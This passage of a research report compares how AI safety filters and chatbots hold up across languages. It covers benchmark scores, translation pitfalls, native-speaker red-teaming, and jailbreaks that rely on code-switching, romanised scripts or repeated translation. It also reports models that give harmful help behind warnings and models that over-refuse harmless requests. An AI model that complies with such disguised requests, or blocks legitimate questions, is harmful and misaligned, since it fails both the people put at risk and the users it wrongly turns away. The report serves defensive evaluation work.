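2. XLM-R turned each translated request into a list of numbers, and they averaged the lists to get one point for each language.
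3. A standard clustering method, k-means, sorted the points into eight groups of nearby languages.
4. They picked one to three languages from each group, 13 in all.

The groups reflect how XLM-R represents languages and only partly match language families. Hindi and Tamil belong to different families but share a group, and Esperanto is grouped with Filipino, Indonesian and Javanese. The 13 training languages are Spanish, English, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. Bansal and Mishra call them all high-resource, but Deng and colleagues class Swahili as low-resource.

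They then trained the filter on about 30,000 labelled English examples and machine translations of them into the other twelve languages. Over six test sets, the larger version, CREST-Large, had an average F1 score of 86.3% in English and 84.8% in eleven low-resource languages left out of training. Its lowest average was 82.6%, in Icelandic. The smaller CREST-Base did worse, with a low of 77.7% in Thai.

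Further experiments tested how much training data in an additional language helps. A filter trained only in Hindi scored 83.9% in Assamese, compared with 84.7% for one trained in Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi filter scored 86.1%, slightly better than the Sindhi filter's 85.6%. A developer that already had Hindi data would therefore gain almost nothing by paying for data in either language. But the choice of the first language mattered, since across 15 languages in the same group, the Hindi filter averaged 85.6% and the Sindhi filter only 78.0%.

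The evidence that grouping the languages helps is weaker. Training in Hindi beat training in Chinese by 3.6 points on six languages from Hindi's group, but training in Chinese was only 0.8 points better on six from the Chinese group. Bansal and Mishra report no comparison with 13 languages chosen another way, so the clustering may have contributed little.

### What the average scores conceal

Four of the six test sets contain only harmful requests. A filter can't raise a false alarm on such a set, so one that blocked everything would score 100%. The F1 score on these sets converts directly into the share of requests that the filter caught:

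share caught = F1 / (2 − F1)

On StrongREJECT, one of the four, CREST-Large's F1 score was 96.4% in English and 91.3% in Hausa. The scores differ by only 5.1 points, but they mean that the filter missed 7% of the requests in English and 16% in Hausa.

Another set, from JailbreakBench, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A filter that blocked everything would score 66.7% there, so a score near that level is poor:

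| Language | Average F1, six sets | StrongREJECT requests missed | F1 on the half-harmless set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3% | 7% | 78.1% |
| Javanese | 86.3% | 4% | 74.9% |
| Georgian | 85.0% | 6% | 74.2% |
| Thai | 84.7% | 8% | 68.6% |
| Hausa | 83.9% | 16% | 71.5% |
| Icelandic | 82.6% | 14% | 74.4% |

The average gap between English and the eleven languages is about 4 points on the two sets that include harmless requests, compared with 1.6 points across all six sets.

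The tests outside English use machine translations, as the training data does, so they may overstate how well the filter would handle what people actually write. CREST-Large caught only about 40% of a set of harmful questions that researchers had collected about local cultures.

Even a set of a hundred does not include every language that attackers have already used. The published groups include Scots Gaelic but not Zulu, Hmong or Guarani, the other three languages used in the 2023 attack on GPT-4.

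### Languages claimed and languages tested

Developers usually advertise a filter by the number of languages it supports, which can be much larger than the number in which anyone has tested it:

| Filter | Languages claimed | Languages in the safety training data | Languages in the developers' main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | 100 | 13 | 27 |
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 13 named, plus a small share of others | 40 for prompts, 17 for replies |
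| HaloGuard | 46 besides English | 46 besides English | 17 |

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a filter called PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples, a mix of translations and real conversations, and compared it with older filters. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test, PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 91.3% in English to 83.2% in the other languages, while the score of DuoGuard, a 29-language filter, fell from 91.8% to 50.5%. But on XSafety, another multilingual test, PolyGuard's score roughly halved outside English. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, including Hindi, Thai and Arabic, but none from sub-Saharan Africa.

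Qwen3Guard's figure of 119 languages comes from the language model it is built on. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), Chinese and English make up nearly half of the safety examples, and all languages outside the top 13 together make up 5.6%. The 8-billion-parameter version still did well on RTP-LX, with an F1 score of 92.1% in English and an average of 83.9% in 30 less prominent languages. The report gives no separate scores for those 30, so the lowest could be much lower than the average.

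Those scores depend on a Qwen3Guard setting. The filter labels messages safe, unsafe or controversial, and a company can choose whether to treat the controversial ones as safe or unsafe. Counting them as safe lowers the RTP-LX score by 17 points in English but by 40 points in the 30 other languages, to 43.9%. A company that chose this lenient setting after testing it in English could lose far more protection in other languages than it realised.

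### When a script becomes a warning sign

A filter learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If a developer translates only harmful requests into Amharic, every Amharic example in the training data is harmful. The filter can then classify them all correctly just by recognising the script.

An early version of HaloGuard learned this shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that this version flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware, the company behind the filter, responded by pairing each type of harmful request with a harmless one that shared its topic and many of its words. A request for help with arson, for example, was paired with one about investigating fires. Astroware then translated both kinds of request into all 46 languages, so that the filter could not rely on the script or on alarming words to identify harmful requests.

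The training data can also contain too many harmless examples. Translators typically refused 5 to 20% of the harmful requests in each language, but few of the harmless ones. In one early mixture, harmless translations made up about two-thirds of the data, and the filter began to miss harmful requests in English. Astroware now limits how many examples each language can contribute.

The correction worked only partly. These are the error rates of the finished filters on PolyGuard's test prompts, where a false alarm means flagging a harmless prompt:

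| Languages | False alarms, small version | Harm missed, small version | False alarms, large version | Harm missed, large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
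| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The paper calls the last two groups "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but the test includes only one language from each. The test has no African languages, although HaloGuard was trained on seven.

Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic have about the same false-alarm rate as English, so an unfamiliar script alone no longer seems to trigger the filter. Astroware attributes the poor results in Hindi and Thai to a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% in English. The cause is still unclear, because this explanation doesn't fit the company's own figures. The share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, yet those languages had far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples should also make the filter miss harm, not flag harmless prompts.

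### What over-refusal costs speakers

HaloGuard wrongly flags 22% of the harmless English prompts in this test, which suggests that they are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones, so it would probably block a much smaller share of everyday messages. But harmful requests are rare in everyday use, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 Hindi messages are harmful, and that a filter catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would block about 500 harmless messages to stop nine harmful ones. Many of the people it blocked, such as a nurse with a question about overdoses or a fraud victim trying to understand a scam, would have good reasons for asking about dangerous subjects.

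A company could make the filter less sensitive in Hindi, but the filter would then miss more harmful messages. HaloGuard already misses more harmful messages and wrongly flags more harmless ones in Hindi than in English, so changing the cut-off can't give Hindi speakers the same service as English speakers. The filter has to get better at distinguishing harmful Hindi messages from harmless ones.

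Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors in eleven languages, using hate-speech tests that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmless messages were deliberate look-alikes, such as replies that quote an insult in order to condemn it. The harmful ones expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. Five of the languages show the range:

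| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi, in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless messages in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. A developer needs to measure both errors. Both filters often fail to recognise hatred in Hindi written this way, yet someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that they treat Hindi speakers best. Only the differences between languages in missed hate were larger than chance would produce; the differences in false alarms were not.

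A bigger filter helped most where the small one was already adequate. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often a filter rates a random hateful message as more harmful than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing the smallest Qwen3Guard with the 8B version raised the average across nine languages from 65% to 81%. In Arabic the figure rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%.

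These filters are designed to check requests to a chatbot, so detecting hate speech is not their main purpose. The researchers work for or advise a company that sells a different kind of harm detector, though they tested none of its products.

### Filters on African conversations

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) built a test from questions that 155 experts in six African countries wrote to provoke harmful answers. The experts included doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should respond in that country. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages. After removing poor translations, the researchers had 2,307 test items in ten languages.

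They scored the filters with everything in English, with only the conversations translated, and with the rules translated too:

| Filter | All in English | Conversations translated | Rules also translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
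| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |

NeMoGuard, trained for English, became almost useless. PolyGuard's scores stayed steady but low. About half of the conversations break the rules, so a filter that flagged everything would score around 67%.

The English version describes the same African situations as the translated ones, so the drops in score mostly reflect the change of language and any translation errors, not a lack of local knowledge. A lack of local knowledge may matter more in explaining the low scores in English. But the first five filters in the table apply fixed rules, so they would also score badly wherever the test's rules differ from theirs.

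The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a company's rules as input, and they performed better when those rules stayed in English. The same was true of 11 of the 15 models in the study, which also included general-purpose models. A company that moderates Igbo conversations may therefore get better results by leaving its policy in English.

Results also varied between the African languages. With everything translated, the average error rate was 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja.

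### Checking an English translation

If filters work best in English, a company could translate messages into English before filtering them. It would then need to maintain only one filter, in the language with the most safety data, and English-speaking staff could review its mistakes.

Results from Bansal and Mishra suggest how much translating prompts into English before filtering might help. On IndicSafe, the South Asian test, CREST-Large scored 81.8% on prompts in the original languages and 84.9% on English versions. WalledGuard, an English-only filter of about the same size, scored 88.1% on the English versions. This is a best case, because the English versions may be the dataset's own text rather than machine translations.

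The approach also works only if translation preserves harmful meaning. Kumar and colleagues had people judge 50 English texts and their translations in each of 16 languages. The majority verdicts on the original and the translation nearly always matched, with an agreement score of 0.94 out of 1. However, most of those languages have plenty of digital text. When a translation makes a harmful request innocent, as some Bengali translations in MultiJail did, a filter would rightly let it through.

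Most measurements of translation failures come from translation out of English, which filter developers use to produce training data. Translation into English is usually easier, so failure rates may be lower in a live system, but the same kinds of failure can occur.

A translator built on a language model may refuse to translate a message. Astroware found a Swahili refusal labelled as a harmless message in its training data, because its check recognised only English refusals. A missed refusal could do more harm in a live system. If an English filter received "I can't help with that" in place of a bomb-making request, it would let the message through, and the original request would reach the chatbot. Astroware now compares each translation with 16 typical refusals and discards close matches. A company that translates live messages could flag the original message when its translation closely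 matches a refusal.

Translators can also garble a text or neutralize its tone. One of Astroware's providers produced repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba translations. *HaloGuard 1.0* also reports that models tend to turn slang into neutral, formal prose, though it doesn't say how often. A threat could lose its force before it reaches the filter. To prevent this, Astroware has the model describe a message's tone first and then translate the message in that tone.

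The translator can't handle some languages. Abdullahi and colleagues had to drop Tumbuka from their test because its translations scored close to zero out of 100. That score may be too low, since a language model assigned it and may itself be poor at Tumbuka. In an Amharic trial at Astroware, a model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. Either way, a company can't rely on a filter that reads only the translation if it can't tell whether the translation is good.

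Translation also adds delay. Half of Astroware's translations were longer than 51 tokens, and the longest was 553. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a typical message would take half a second to translate and the longest more than five seconds. Checking replies this way is even harder, because a translator usually has to wait for the end of a sentence, while one version of Qwen3Guard can check a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it.

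### How many links a shared filter leaves

In the earlier weakest-link game, sorting 100 languages into ten fully protected groups raised the defender's chance of success from 5% to 50%. With eight groups, as in CREST, it would be 60%. But each language the filter doesn't cover remains a separate point to defend. If the chatbot wrote ten such languages well, there would be 18 points to defend, and the chance of success would fall to 28%.

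Within the groups, imperfect protection can still be worthwhile. In the earlier budget example, a filter had to stop only 55% of harmful answers in each language to replace all the separate work. On the four sets of purely harmful requests, CREST-Large caught at least 69% in each of the eleven untrained languages. If it did as well on the requests that the chatbot would otherwise answer, it would easily exceed 55%. It caught 40% of the culturally specific questions, which would be too low.

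An update can also make a chatbot better at Zulu than its filter or translator, so the filter may miss harmful text that the chatbot can now process or write. Each time the company updates the chatbot, it therefore has to check whether the filter and translator handle each language as well as the chatbot does.

When several languages share one filter, a disguise that gets a harmful request past the filter in English may work in all of them, and some disguises may work only in translation. Astroware trained HaloGuard on more than 60 kinds of disguise, such as role-play and false claims of authority, but did not translate those examples into other languages. Disguises in other languages were among the most effective attacks that Atil and colleagues tried, so a company that relies on one filter should test those first.

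## Tests by native speakers, and tests of dialects and mixed languages

Most tests outside English, with plain or disguised requests, use prompts machine-translated from English. A native speaker can word a request as local people would and push back when the model refuses. They can also tell when a polite reply amounts to a refusal, or when a reply full of warnings still gives harmful help. Tests with native speakers are slow and cover few languages, but they can make some languages look much less safe than they did in automated tests.

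### Human testers against a program

Marx and Dunaiski compared human and automated attacks in English and four languages of southern and eastern Africa. They began with 537 English conversations in which people had led a model to a harmful answer over several messages. They put these through Google Translate and kept only 55 whose meaning survived translation well. In the automated test, a program sent the messages to a model one after another, whatever the model replied. In the human test, native speakers corrected the first message and then continued the conversation in their own way, for up to ten messages. These are the shares of conversations that ended in a harmful answer:

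| Language | Program | Human testers | Lowest and highest tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 79% and 94% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 87% and 91% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | Only one tester |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 29% and 79% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 37% and 74% |
| All conversations | 59.8% | 75.8% | |

The overall rise of 16 points is probably partly due to which testers completed the most conversations, because the unweighted average of the five human rates is only 72.1%.

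Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether these attacks succeed. In Zulu and Xhosa, the program often got irrelevant or nonsensical replies, so poor translation probably lowered its success rates. But the English testers, who had nothing to translate, gained 15 points, more than the Zulu and Xhosa testers did. Being able to respond to the model seems to matter at least as much as good translation.

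The comparison may also overstate the human advantage. The automated rates cover 385 conversations per language, 55 with each of seven models. The human testers used only three models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had resisted the program best, was not among them. The testers also judged whether their own attempts had succeeded.

The Swahili result, where the human tester did hardly better than the program, is too weak to support any conclusion. It comes from one person who succeeded in 19 of 30 conversations, so the tester's true success rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 78%. Differences between testers matter even more. If the least successful Zulu tester had been the only one, humans would have appeared 20 points worse than the program.

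A developer worried about attackers should probably pay more attention to the best tester than to the average one, since a skilled attacker could match the best tester's results. In Zulu, the best tester succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the program. These rates come from older models and are weak evidence about current ones, but it is still true that a model can pass an automated test in a language because the test's translations are bad.

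### Human graders in ten languages

Native speakers are also useful for grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first presented the test in early 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

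The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, copyright, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and produced more than 6,000 translations in nine other languages. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations. The institutes sent the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and had both a model and native speakers grade the answers. An answer counted as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant.

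Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. The models did worst on the jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model answered only about half of them acceptably. English was not always the safest language, and on privacy it scored up to 14 points below the best language.

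The model judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure, so the judge alone could not have shown whether Japanese was less safe than English. The judge's errors also did not follow the amount of digital text in each language, since Japanese has far more than Swahili.

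The judge and the graders disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. When the judge accepts such answers, the model looks safer than it is. In one example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because of its warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

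Politeness can cause errors in the other direction. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers of those languages may find rude. A program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss many of their indirect refusals and count them as successful attacks.

The results come from a single run, and most languages had only a few graders, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. These results are better evidence that judges need checking than of how the ten languages rank.

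### Stereotypes in nine countries

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government agency for digital technology and media, describes an exercise with many more people. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries to test four models. Another 308 people took part online the following month.

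The testers looked for cultural stereotypes rather than help with crimes, and they wrote as ordinary users would, so the results are more relevant to protecting speakers than to stopping attackers. In Singapore, testers submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Online, the annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104. They rejected about 40% both times, so even native speakers' judgments of what is harmful need to be checked by someone else.

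A single message was enough for 86.1% of the successes. Flattering questions worked particularly well. Models that might not have named the poorest city in China named the richest, and they also said which South Korean province had the prettiest people. A test that translated only insulting stereotypes would miss this weakness.

The regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but concedes that the testers' language skills affected the figures. These shares also depend on how many attempts testers made in each language. If 70% of the attempts were in regional languages, about the same split would appear even if safeguards were equally good in English and the regional languages.

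### People and time

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the Singapore challenge as one of the largest public exercises of outsiders testing finished AI models. Yet it covered only ten languages, including English. Japan alone sent six people from five institutions for three days, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). The joint test of two models had 46 listed contributors. IMDA says human testing and grading take a lot of resources, and is looking for ways to automate them and turn the results into reusable benchmarks.

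The number of testers needed may explain why. If each tester held 30 conversations, as the Swahili tester did, 300 conversations in one language would take ten testers, and 300 in each of 200 languages would take 2,000. They would have to repeat the work for each new model, and they might cover only one type of harm. For example, IMDA's second challenge, described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), brought together more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to test whether AI applications leak data, so it adds little evidence about stereotypes.

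Developers can reserve human testers for the languages that an automated screen flags, but the Zulu result shows that a screen could miss languages that need them. Bad translations lowered the number of harmful answers in Zulu, so a screen that counted only harmful answers would pass it. A safer rule would also flag any language in which the model gives many irrelevant replies, unless speakers of that language confirm that the model can't use it.

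### Separating the language from the setting

A Korean speaker who asks about a crime may also mention Korean laws, places and institutions. Translation changes the language but leaves the setting in the United States, so an ordinary translated test can't show which of the two affects the model. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, varied them separately. Researchers at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute built 1,235 tasks about subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. For the 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions, they made four versions:

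| | US setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | Original request | Korean names and institutions replace the US ones |
| **Korean** | Translation only | Translation, with Korean names and institutions |

The other 565 tasks have no local references, so they needed only English and Korean versions. Native speakers translated and adapted the tasks by hand.

Each task has up to seven yes/no questions about what an answer gives away, with weights from 1 to 3 for how dangerous the information is. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores

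100 × (total weight of the questions answered yes) / (total weight of all the questions)

If the questions have weights of 1, 2 and 3, an answer that gives away the first two items scores 50. The effect of language is the average score in English minus the average score in Korean. The effect of setting is the average fall in score when Korean details replace US ones, with the language held constant.

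Across 14 models, switching the language to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. On the tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models were safer in Korean. In English, all 14 were safer when the setting was Korean. Even models built in South Korea mostly followed this pattern, although for two of them the effect of switching languages was about 7 points smaller when the setting was already Korean.

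Korean seems to have been safer partly because of how the researchers wrote the attacks. Testers had refined them over many attempts against models such as GPT and Claude, using role-play and other tricks that depend on wording. Translation may have spoiled these tricks. To check, Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and sent each request in one or two plain sentences. The models complied with only 9.6% of these, and the average gap between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points.

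That small average combines two opposite results. The five closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, were still 4.5 points safer in Korean. The five open models from outside South Korea complied with plain requests 6.0 points more often in Korean. Those open models therefore show the familiar weakness to translation, but the elaborate English attacks hid it.

A fairer comparison would include attacks that Korean speakers had refined in Korean, along with English translations. Without those, the test doesn't measure how well a determined Korean-speaking attacker would do. Lee and colleagues note that in an earlier test called CAGE, adapted Korean prompts were more successful than direct translations.

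Some of the extra safety in Korean also came from general reluctance. Models refused harmless requests more often in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as often. Reluctance doesn't explain the whole difference, because 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean even when Lee and colleagues excluded refusals. In roughly a third of the cases where a model was safe in one version and unsafe in another, the model identified the trick in its written reasoning but complied anyway. This resembles the earlier evidence of models that register harm in a low-resource language without refusing.

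### Dialects and regional languages

A result for "Korean" or "Swahili" describes one way of writing the language, usually the standard one, but some languages have no standard written form. Cantonese, with more than 85 million native speakers, is one of them, so the Canadian team in the joint test chose Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters. Machine translation kept drifting into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily. The team then graded the answers as Hong Kong immigrants in Canada might, and found that some prompts no longer described anything improper under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues note that safety tests in Cantonese are practical only for a defined audience.

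Prompts written by native speakers can still leave out dialects and slang. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, most of them short questions or commands like those a real user might type. All are in Standard Albanian, without slang or the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk. Zaghouani and colleagues warn that the set may underestimate the risk, since people often express harmful ideas informally.

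Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, measured how much the variety matters in Indonesia. They put the same 500 prompts into formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, with native speakers correcting every translation. These are the shares of unsafe answers from six of the ten models they tested (a dash means they did not test that combination):

| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
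|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| SeaLLMs v3 | 7.2% | 9.2% | 14.0% | – | – |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | – |
| Sailor2 | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% | – |

Eight of the ten models were less safe in colloquial than in formal Indonesian, but usually by only 1 to 3 points. The regional languages made a bigger difference. SahabatAI, a model made for Indonesia, gave unsafe answers more than twice as often in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian. The least safe variety depended on the model. It was Minangkabau for GPT-4o and Sundanese for Claude.

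GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, which could have biased the comparison between models. The prompts are direct questions without jailbreaks, and many concern misinformation, religion or local customs. Like the Singapore challenge, *IndoSafety* is better evidence of the risks to ordinary users than of what an attacker could achieve.

The prompts that drew unsafe answers only partly overlapped between varieties. For pairs of varieties, Azmi and colleagues divided the number of prompts that drew unsafe answers in both by the number that did so in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.342 for SahabatAI. If 100 prompts drew unsafe answers in each variety, about 51 would do so in both and 149 in at least one, so an attacker who tried a second variety would succeed with about 49% more prompts. For Sailor2 the ratio was 0.526, and the attacker would succeed with about 31% more.

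Safety training in one variety helped the others much more than the overlap in their failures would suggest. Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 on 2,014 other prompts in formal Indonesian, each with a safe reply. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 40.2% to 7.0% in formal Indonesian and from 32.8% to 5.8% in colloquial Indonesian. In Javanese and Sundanese it ended at 9.0%. The model scored nearly as well as before on six Indonesian benchmarks, but the study did not measure over-refusal. For developers, this is the most encouraging result on dialects because it suggests that safety data in a standard language can also make a model safer in related varieties.

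### Mixed languages and other scripts

People who speak several languages often mix them in the same message, and many write their language in Latin letters because that is easier on a phone or keyboard. The title of *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun* (2025), a study of mixed Hindi and English, does both. It means "hate speech and discrimination" and combines Hindi words with English ones spelled roughly as they sound. The Frontier Model Forum lists transliteration, dialect and code-switching among the weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

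*Minionese* tests such changes separately. It takes 385 harmful requests in 18 languages and sends them to three small models in four forms:

- **Translation:** the whole request is in the other language.
- **Code-switching:** most of the request stays in English, and only the part that makes it harmful is in the other language.
- **Transliteration:** the translated request is in a different script, such as Korean in Latin letters.
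- **Translation-like phrasing:** a program translates the request into the other language, back into English and into the other language again, which leaves it slightly unnatural.

The same requests in the same language got very different results depending on their form:

| Language and model | Translated once | Translated repeatedly | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 48% | 99% |
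| Korean, Aya Expanse 8B | 14% | 51% | 98% |

A developer who tested only ordinary translations would have called both models fairly safe in these languages. The effect of repeated translation is especially awkward because the result is still Hindi or Korean in its usual script. Even a careful test in one language therefore measures only the phrasings it includes.

Code-switching was the most consistent attack. Requests that mixed languages succeeded fairly often at every resource level, whereas plain translation worked mainly in languages with less digital text. Mixed requests using Zulu succeeded 85% of the time on Llama and 62% on Aya, and those using Guarani succeeded 46% of the time on Llama and 42% on Aya.

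These figures probably overstate what an attacker would gain, since *Minionese* counts any answer that is not a refusal as a success. An answer passed the coherence check if it was at least 20 characters long and a program could recognise its language. A small model that misread romanised Korean and wrote fluently about something else would therefore count as jailbroken. The 99% for Hindi may include many such answers. But Hindi in Latin letters matters more in practice, because so many people write it that way. In the earlier hate-speech test, one filter, Qwen3Guard 8B, missed 77% of the hateful messages in romanised Hindi.

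The success rate on Qwen2.5 7B fell from 75% for translated Yoruba to 0% for "transliterated" Yoruba. This looks like an error in the conversion, because Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet and romanising it should change little except the accents.

*Minionese* proposes a different cause for each failure. It suggests that romanisation prevents the model from recognising the harm at all, while code-switching disrupts whatever part of the model identifies the language. These explanations are still guesses, because most of the paper's measurements inside the models come from plain translations. If they are right, a fix for one form may not help with another. The paper also leaves open whether larger models fail in the same way.

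### Links that nobody can list

Earlier calculations counted each language as one point a developer must defend, for a total of about 7,000, but people can also mix languages, which removes that limit. A speaker of two languages who can write each word of a ten-word request in either one has 1,022 mixed versions to choose from. A hundred languages form 4,950 pairs, which gives about 5 million mixed versions of the request, not counting changes in script or spelling. Many would be ungrammatical, but a model may still understand them. Testing each pair with 300 prompts would take about 1.5 million prompts, compared with 60,000 for testing 200 languages separately.

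Defences hold or fail together across many versions, and work on one version can protect others, as the training in formal Indonesian did. Defence would be hopeless if every version were a separate point in the weakest-link game, so its difficulty depends on how many groups of versions need separate protection. Nobody has counted these groups for any model. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters probably belong to different groups.

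A developer can at least test a random sample of mixtures. If all 300 mixtures in a sample get safe answers, fewer than 1% of mixtures made in the same way are likely to fail. But an attacker doesn't have to choose at random, or stop after one failure. Suppose only five of the 1,022 versions of a request succeed, or about 0.5%. The model would pass the 300-prompt test 22% of the time. An attacker who tried the versions in random order would find one that worked after about 170 attempts on average, and a program could make that many attempts in minutes.

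Safeguards that don't depend on recognising each version are therefore more valuable here. A company that watches for suspicious accounts is much more likely to notice 170 attempts than one. It can also concentrate on filtering replies, because the model writes those, while an attacker can vary the wording of a request almost without limit. When Azmi and colleagues checked three models, most replies were in the language of the prompt. The main exception was GPT-4o, which often answered Minangkabau prompts in Indonesian. A filter for replies might then have far fewer forms to cover than a filter for requests. Attackers could respond by asking for the answer in a mixture of languages or an unusual script, so the company would have to test how well the model writes in those forms and whether the filter still works on them.

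## What developers cover and what attackers do

No developer can test every language, let alone every mixture of languages, so each has to decide where to stop. The Frontier Model Forum gives advice on this in its July 2026 brief on the most serious kinds of misuse: advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Three tiers of languages

The Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers. The first would get full evaluation, and developers would choose its languages by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, the resources available, and the variety of language families and scripts. The second would get basic evaluation. Low-resource languages, in the third, would get a safety floor and funding for some targeted research. For jailbreaks and other adversarial tests, the Forum recommends including more languages, because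 attackers can exploit any language, even one that few people use.

This exception brings the plan closer to the equalising rule, under which a developer spends on whichever languages offer an attacker the most. Without it, a developer could test Spanish and Hindi in depth and do the minimum in Zulu, even if attackers had the most to gain there. But the Forum doesn't specify how much broader the threshold should be. It also doesn't define the safety floor, weight the criteria or suggest how many languages belong in each tier, so two developers could follow the advice and end up with very different lists.

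A lower standard for the third tier can satisfy the equalising rule, but only while the model's answers in those languages are poor. Suppose a developer wants to keep the attacker's gain at or below 0.09 in every language. If answers in a low-resource language have a usefulness of 0.3, the developer can tolerate an attack success rate of 30% there. If the next model raises the usefulness to 0.9, the limit falls to 10%. A developer who assigned languages to tiers by population would have no reason to move this one, because its number of speakers hasn't changed.

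The Forum also recommends measuring usefulness by how far the model takes people beyond what they could achieve without it, rather than by comparing its answer with a good one in English. It wants developers to establish what web searches in each language already provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model supplies 60% of the steps for some harmful task when asked in Hausa. Someone who reads only Hausa might find 10% of the steps online, so the model adds 50 percentage points. Someone who reads English, and writes in Hausa only to get round the safeguards, might already have found 50%, so the same answer adds 10 percentage points.

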